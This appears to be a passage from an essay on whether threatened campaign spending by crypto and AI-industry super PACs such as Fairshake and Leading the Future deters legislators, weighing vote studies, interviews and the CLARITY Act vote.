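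A researcher who compared spending with votes would find two supporters who received nothing, and might conclude that money was irrelevant. Ferguson and colleagues' method has this problem. They count the money a candidate received and subtract what crypto groups spent against the candidate, so a Democrat who voted yes out of fear of a future attack would appear uninfluenced by money.

If threats of campaign spending deter legislators, one would expect them to drop or soften bills soon after a threat, and those facing election soon to do so more than others. A researcher could count AI safety bills before and after Leading the Future began in August 2025, comparing states where it campaigned with similar states where it didn't. The comparison would be difficult because the group has reason to campaign where such bills are most likely.

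Some evidence suggests that legislators respond to outside spending. Balles, Matter and Stutzer compared this spending with House votes on more than 1,100 bills between 2005 and 2018. Members tended to vote with the groups that spent on their races, even when the researchers compared each member's votes only with that member's other votes. The pattern therefore can't be explained simply by groups backing members who had always agreed with them. The study doesn't show whether members were afraid of being attacked or grateful for help, and groups may have started spending on members who were already changing their minds.

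Accounts from people in politics suggest the same thing. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement about political donations to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A lobbyist interviewed by Baumgartner and colleagues complained that an ally in Congress voted the right way but refused to "twist arms" because he hoped to raise money from the high-tech industry. A study of votes would have missed this effect, since the prospect of donations didn't change his vote.

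Fairshake's behavior in 2026 fits a strategy of deterrence. Axios reported that in May it had $165 million and had not announced which races it would enter. In the previous election cycle, it had already said by March 2024 that it would target Brown. Keeping its targets secret gave more Democrats a reason to be careful. The secrecy also angered Republicans, who had promoted the industry's bills and wanted to know whether Fairshake would oppose Brown again.

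The September vote on the CLARITY Act is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. If fear of Fairshake had been decisive, Democrats running in November should have been more willing to support the bill than colleagues who did not face re-election until 2030. None of the Democrats running in November voted for it, not even Jon Ossoff, who was seeking re-election in closely divided Georgia. Davis-Diver noted that the industry had regularly threatened to repeat what it did in Ohio. Illinois likewise passed a law on frontier AI while Leading the Future was still campaigning against Alex Bores in New York.

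These cases show that some legislators weren't deterred, but they can't show how many others decided not to write a bill. Those decisions are the hardest to find. Threats can also backfire. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) warned in March that Democrats would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat them.
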